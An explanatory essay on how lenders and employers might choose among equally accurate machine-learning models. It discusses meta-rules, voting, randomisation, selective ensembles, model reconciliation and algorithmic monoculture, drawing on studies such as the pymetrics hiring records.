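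Black and colleagues reply that US credit law guards against arbitrariness whether or not an applicant can go elsewhere. The legislative record of the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) refers to protecting consumers from "inaccurate or arbitrary information" in their credit reports. Both the FCRA and ECOA require lenders to give unsuccessful applicants the main reasons for the decision. Black and colleagues think this requirement makes lenders more careful, because applicants may question the model if a reason seems unrelated to default.

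They concede that these notices explain a decision without justifying how the lender makes decisions. A lender has to provide that justification only when it faces a disparate impact claim, and in its 2026 rule the CFPB denies that ECOA allows such claims. A truthful notice can also omit that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Creel and Hellman offer other purposes for the duty to give reasons. It helps expose prohibited motives, shows applicants what they could improve and lets them correct false data. None of these purposes requires a general right against arbitrary decisions. The law therefore shows that Congress cared about careless lending decisions, but it doesn't settle whether an unexplained choice between good models is a wrong.

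Pauline Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that nobody is entitled to a particular model, and uses this argument to defend efforts to reduce racial bias. By the same reasoning, a rejected applicant doesn't seem to be entitled to the model that would have approved them.

Black and colleagues agree that applicants aren't entitled to approval just because an equally accurate model would have approved them. But they argue that the rejection wasn't necessary for accuracy either. On this view, the lender owes applicants a reason for its choice of model, but not the loan. It could give that reason without changing any decisions. Black and colleagues still disagree with Creel and Hellman about whether a single private lender owes applicants a reason at all.

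### Second chances and algorithmic monoculture

Creel and Hellman do object when every employer rejects the same people. They imagine 1,000 job applicants, ten of them qualified. One model picks nine of the ten but misses Juan, and an equally accurate model misses Alice instead. Juan can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the first model, but he is shut out of the whole field if they all do. The second model would have served the employers equally well, so their own interests give them no reason to exclude Juan rather than Alice. Creel and Hellman think exclusion on this scale does enough harm to need a justification, and that even a model's usefulness to employers might not justify it.

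Black and colleagues share this worry about algorithmic monoculture and see predictive multiplicity as a natural protection against it. Even if all lenders maximise accuracy, they may use different models, so one may approve an applicant whom another rejects. But disagreement between lenders also makes their decisions look arbitrary. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale drew that conclusion in 2014 from a study of 500,000 files. For 29% of the people in it, the three credit bureaus' scores were 50 or more points apart.

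Black and colleagues attribute much of this gap to predictive multiplicity, assuming that the bureaus had similar information, predicted the same thing and could reach similar accuracy. The 29% figure cannot confirm that assumption, because even identical models would give different scores if the bureaus held different records about the same person.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas acknowledge that they welcome this disagreement in one place and treat it as a threat in another. The two positions are compatible up to a point, because lenders could each have good, documented reasons for their models and still choose different ones. That would answer the complaint about unconsidered choices and preserve the applicant's second chance, although the applicant's luck would still depend on which lender they approached first.

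The protection multiplicity gives depends on how different the models are. In an interview with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Creel distinguished a strong form of monoculture, in which one algorithm dominates a sector, from a weaker and more typical form, in which developers build algorithms in similar ways from similar data. Creel and four co-authors studied mainly the weaker form. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained the records of pymetrics, which screens job applicants with online games. The records covered 3.4 million applicants and 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

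For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees in the relevant role from random profiles in its database. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applicants, which the researchers counted as rejection because employers would probably not consider those people further. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. As a rough comparison, if every application had an independent 42% chance of failing, about 3% of people would fail all four and about 0.02% would fail all ten. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also significantly below the observed rate for every number of applications.

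Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, assuming that companies decided independently predicted the share of applicants rejected everywhere very well. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, and weak ones would fail repeatedly even if employers' models were unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' quality or of how well the models predicted success at work, so they could not tell whether the people who kept failing deserved better.

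They also ran a random sample of applicants through the models for jobs those applicants had not applied for. They obtained results for 939 people and 495 models, and every person received a recommendation from at least 52 of the models. But people apply to only some of the available jobs. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real applications through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job below 0.1%. It would have taken ten if the decisions had been independent.

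The models in this study predicted suitability for different jobs, so the study does not measure how often equally accurate models for the same job would agree. It does show that many models protect applicants less than many independent models would. Applicants could retake the games only after 330 days, so one set of results counted in all their applications during that time. Black and colleagues had warned that vendors might sell the same tool to several clients. At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one company, and the few people who applied to two companies that shared a model got the same score from both.

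## How should a developer choose among equally accurate models?

Black and colleagues object to lenders using a model that nobody consciously chose, so they propose a procedure that requires a deliberate choice and leaves a record of it. The developer first decides which conditions, beyond accuracy, a model must meet. If several models meet them, the developer then decides how to treat people who get different results from those models.

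### The meta-rule

They call the list of conditions a meta-rule. In their example, a loan model must be more than 95% accurate, use only features from the applicant's recent banking activity, and have nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups. The true positive rate is the share of reliable borrowers the model approves. In the lending example above, Model 1 approves all 60 reliable borrowers in group A but only 40 of the 50 in group B, so it would fail the last condition. Model 2 approves 92% of reliable borrowers in group A and 90% in group B, so it would probably meet that condition. Both models would fail the first condition because they are only 90% accurate.

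A developer who wants a small racial disparity should include a limit on that disparity in the meta-rule, because banning a feature may not reduce it. The restriction to recent banking activity therefore needs a justification other than reducing the disparity.

Developers have to justify every condition in writing. They should also record how much money, data and skilled staff they had, so that an applicant, auditor or regulator can judge whether they searched hard enough. The stopping rule that Hays and colleagues proposed would fit well in this record. Much of the search may require little extra work, because developers already train many versions of a model while tuning its settings and then keep the most accurate one. Under a meta-rule, they would instead keep every version that meets the conditions.

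But the conditions are choices too. A lender could also defend a 94% threshold, or equal approval rates in place of equal true positive rates, and each version of the rule would allow different models, which would reject different people. A developer could also pick a model first and then write a rule that it satisfies. Setting the rule before testing any models would prevent this, though Black and colleagues do not require it.

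### Three ways to settle the remaining disagreement

Black, Raghavan and Barocas offer three techniques for handling acceptable models. All three work with a random sample of these models, so the developer does not need a complete list.

- Mode aggregation uses the mode predictor, which gives each person the majority prediction.
- Randomised prediction draws a new model at random for every prediction.
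- Random model selection draws one model at random and uses it for everybody.

Suppose that ten models satisfy the meta-rule and four of them approve a particular applicant. The techniques would treat her as follows:

| Technique | Chance of approval at one lender | If she reapplies there with the same record | Chance that five lenders all reject her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode aggregation | 0 | Same answer | 100% |
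| Randomised prediction | 40% | A new 40% chance | About 8% |
| Random model selection | 40% before the draw | Same answer | About 8% |

The 8% is 0.6⁵, and it assumes that the five lenders draw independently from the same ten models.

Black and colleagues recommend mode aggregation for a central authority such as a government, which has a special legal duty to decide consistently. The mode predictor is least likely to disagree with a randomly drawn acceptable model. If 60% of the models reject an applicant, the mode predictor does too, so it disagrees with 40% of them, whereas approval would conflict with 60%.

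They suggest randomised prediction for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show. If 70% of models predict that a user prefers credit card ads and 30% predict car ads, the mode predictor will show only credit card ads, while randomised prediction will show a mixture. The effects of chance average out over hundreds of ads. But a loan applicant may get only one draw, and two applicants with identical records could get opposite answers.

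For private hiring and lending, Black, Raghavan and Barocas prefer that each company select a model at random. Each company then treats its own applicants consistently, but companies differ from one another, which avoids the monoculture that would result if they all used the same mode predictor. Black and colleagues argue that leaving companies to build their own models doesn't ensure this variety, because companies that buy from the same vendor or rely on the same credit scores can end up with the same model unintentionally. Shared vendors and scores also make independent random selection hard to arrange, since a lender that selects its own model at random can't make its competitors do the same.

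### Does the result still satisfy the meta-rule?

A majority vote of acceptable models may not be acceptable. For example, suppose two groups each contain three people, all of whom would repay, and three models each approve one person per group. Every model has a true positive rate of one third in both groups, so each passes a test for equal true positive rates. In group A, the models all approve the same person, but in group B, each approves a different person. The majority vote then approves one person in group A and nobody in group B, so it fails the test.

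More accurate models limit the damage but don't prevent it. The vote rejects a reliable borrower only if at least half of the models do, so the share of reliable borrowers it rejects is at most twice the models' average. If every model approves 90% of reliable borrowers in both groups, the vote could approve from 80% to 100% of them in either group. Its approval rates for the two groups could therefore differ by nearly 20 points, even though every model treated the groups equally.

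*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a similar problem that Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento found in 2019. Classifiers that each treat similar people similarly may no longer do so when combined into a larger system. The developer therefore has to test the combined model against the meta-rule before using it, a step that Black and colleagues leave out.

Randomised prediction doesn't have this problem, because its expected error rates are the averages of the individual models' rates. In the example, each group would get one approval on average. But it tends to be less accurate than voting, because a random draw keeps the scattered mistakes of single models, some of which a vote cancels out. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) compared ways of combining 25 good models on four data sets about income, reoffending, moving house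 and commuting. Drawing a random model for each person lowered accuracy by 1% to 4% relative to averaging the models' scores, while majority voting stayed within 1%.

### Does a documented choice satisfy the person who loses?

Besides saying that its model is accurate, the lender can now explain to the rejected applicant each condition in the meta-rule and why it follows the majority of the models that pass. This gives her a reason for the procedure, like the one that people who lose a public housing lottery receive. But the lottery gives equally needy applicants the same chance, whereas the majority vote gives this applicant none, although 40% of the acceptable models would approve her. If the lender had drawn a single model instead, her result might be the same as if it had never considered the choice. Only the record would differ, and she may never see it, because the notices that US credit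 law requires only have to state the main reasons for the decision.

For *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2025), Meyer, Kim and colleagues asked 358 US adults what they thought of such remedies. Each person considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, choosing whom to audit for tax or upgrading airline passengers. They rated how fair it was to use a model for the task, learned that a second model matched human experts' decisions equally often but sometimes gave a different answer from the first, and rated the system again. They then made eight choices between pairs of remedies, some of which cost extra.

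Overall fairness ratings did not fall significantly (p = 0.70). Ratings of the outcomes fell by about 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the model rose by about 0.13. This seems to be only weak evidence against the view that multiplicity makes a system unfair, because the survey explained multiplicity before the first rating and no respondent learned that a decision about them personally depended on the choice of model.

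Respondents' preferences between remedies were much clearer. They chose to let a human expert decide in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered this option, but chose a random outcome in only 27.9% of those that offered one. They generally disliked ignoring the disagreement and using the original model, but usually preferred even that to a random outcome. They were fairly comfortable with training a more complex model to resolve the disagreement. They preferred a human more strongly when the stakes were high.

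The random option in the survey resembles randomised prediction, so the result supports Black and colleagues' reluctance to use that technique for loans. It is weaker evidence about random model selection, which the survey did not offer. Meyer and colleagues point out that someone who deals with a system only once faces an unknown outcome whether the developer randomises or ignores the disagreement. They suggest respondents may have valued the predictability of a fixed model.

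### Referring disputed cases to a person

A developer can combine voting with human review by letting the ensemble abstain when the vote is close. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) developed this method in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, and the 2022 paper relies on it to argue for mode aggregation. They train several copies of a model with different random seeds, or with one record left out of the training data, and collect their votes. The ensemble gives a prediction only if a statistical test shows that the majority is large enough to probably match the majority among all the models the training procedure could produce.

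At the usual 5% significance level, five models are too few to produce a decision. If the two answers were equally likely, all five models would agree by chance 2 × 0.5⁵ = 6.25% of the time. With ten models, at least nine have to agree, so the applicant with four votes out of ten would get no automatic decision.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson tested selective ensembles on seven data sets. Among 24 single models that differed only in their random seeds, at least two gave different predictions for 57% of the people in the German Credit test set and for about 4% to 10% of the cases in the other six. No two of the ten-model ensembles they compared gave opposite predictions for the same case. These ensembles abstained on 29% of German Credit cases and on 3% to 6% of cases elsewhere. Using 20 models per ensemble reduced the German Credit abstention rate to 16.5%.

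Zero disagreement means less than it might seem to, because one ensemble may still decide a case on which another abstains. The five-model ensembles also had zero disagreement, because they abstained every time. The method's main achievement is to remove opposite decisions while abstaining on few cases in most data sets. It can also make explanations more consistent. Any two individual models trained on the German Credit data shared, on average, fewer than two of the five features that mattered most to a prediction, which is a problem for a lender that has to state its main reasons. Averaging over an ensemble made the models' top-five lists more similar.

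Someone still has to decide the cases left open. Meyer and colleagues note that abstaining often means doing nothing, which for a loan application amounts to a rejection. Human review becomes expensive when many cases are disputed, so they suggest using an ensemble to reduce the disagreement first and sending reviewers only the cases that remain unclear. Reviewers may also be inconsistent. Lee and colleagues observe that researchers have rarely tested whether disagreement between models affects the decisions people make with them.

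Models can agree and still be wrong. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, looked for a rule for referring cases to a person that would catch more mistakes. Their score is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and 0.5, minus the average amount by which the models' predictions move when the input changes slightly. If the average prediction is 0.62 and small changes move the predictions by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. The rule refers cases with low scores.

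Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned language models with different random seeds, kept 100 good ones for each task and drew 500 random ensembles of each size. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, about 40% of a single model's mistakes went unreviewed. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100, and ten models were enough for most of the improvement. However, the rule could refer up to about a third of all cases on this task, because referrals were capped at the error rate plus 15 percentage points. Banerjee and colleagues also assumed that the human reviewer is always right, which is more plausible for sentence pairs than for predictions of who will repay a loan.

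### Making the models agree

Haghighat and colleagues edit the models until they agree, whereas voting leaves them unchanged. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, finds the two models that disagree most on held-out cases and picks out the people to whom one of them gives clearly higher scores. It then shifts the scores of whichever model predicts worse for these people towards both the observed outcomes and the original average of all the models.

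Suppose one model gives a set of applicants an average repayment probability of 0.70, another gives them 0.50, and the average over all models is 0.58. If 52% of the applicants actually repaid, the first model is less accurate on average for this set. If the method gives equal weight to the actual repayment rate and the average over all models, it lowers the first model's scores for these applicants by 0.15, which brings their average to 0.55. It keeps the change only if the model's error falls by enough, then moves on to other pairs.

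Reconciliation reduced disagreement, measured as the share of cases on which two models' scores differed by more than 0.05, by 91% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to averaging the original scores. Haghighat and colleagues also tried correcting suspicious labels and adjusting each model to the outcomes of similar people. On their own, these steps reduced disagreement much less, but the adjustment brought predictions closer to similar people's outcomes, which reconciliation alone hardly did.

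The accuracy improvements suggest that some disagreement comes from errors that developers can find and fix. But the method also pulls models towards their average, so their later agreement is not independent evidence that they are right. The experiments measured agreement within each edited set, and a lender that started with different models might reach a different consensus. Meyer and colleagues warn that removing disagreement through modelling can hide that there was a choice, which makes a decision harder to challenge. If lenders shared a reconciled model, their applicants would also lose the second chance that random model selection is meant to preserve.

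### When acceptable models exclude the same people

None of the three techniques can help someone whom every acceptable model rejects, and Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Multiplicity* that this group can be large. They simulated a hospital choosing patients for a care programme, using semi-synthetic records that closely mirror a real hospital's. Patients counted as qualified if they would have at least a set number of chronic illnesses the following year. In the main setting, 32% of 1,000 candidates were qualified and the programme had room for 250.

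The researchers produced near-optimal models in four ways and gave the places to the patients each model ranked highest. Many models selected exactly the same patients as another model. Slightly altering the weights of a neural network produced 999 models but only 54 different selections of patients, while retraining on resampled data produced 997 models that each made a different selection.

About 87% of the patients selected were qualified, so any one selection left out roughly 32% of all qualified patients. Depending on the method, 15% to 30% of qualified patients did not appear in any selection. So about half to nearly all of the qualified patients whom one model left out were also left out by all the others.

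The models also limited how fair the selection could be. Even in the fairest selections they produced, Black patients had on average 1.12 to 1.19 times as many chronic illnesses as white patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to be selected. An equally useful selection with a ratio of 0.86 was possible. Averaging the models did not overcome their narrow range of selections, as it favoured older patients more than a random selection of equal quality would have.

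This benchmark is very demanding because it uses hindsight about who became ill. A hospital could not have found the 0.86 selection from the information it had. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the lack of information and recommend collecting better data, especially about groups whose needs existing records capture poorly.

They also recommend lotteries, either weighted by the predictions or limited to people near the cut-off, arguing that people with equal claims to a scarce good deserve equal chances. In their simulation, the share of selected patients who were qualified differed by at most 0.01 on average between the selection a model ranked first and the one it ranked 10,000th. A hospital could therefore draw among thousands of selections with almost no change in that share. But these selections may differ only in a few borderline patients. Swapping any two of the 20 patients just above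 the cut-off for any two of the 20 just below it already gives 36,100 possibilities. Such a lottery would give borderline patients a fairer chance but would not help qualified patients whom every model ranks near the bottom.
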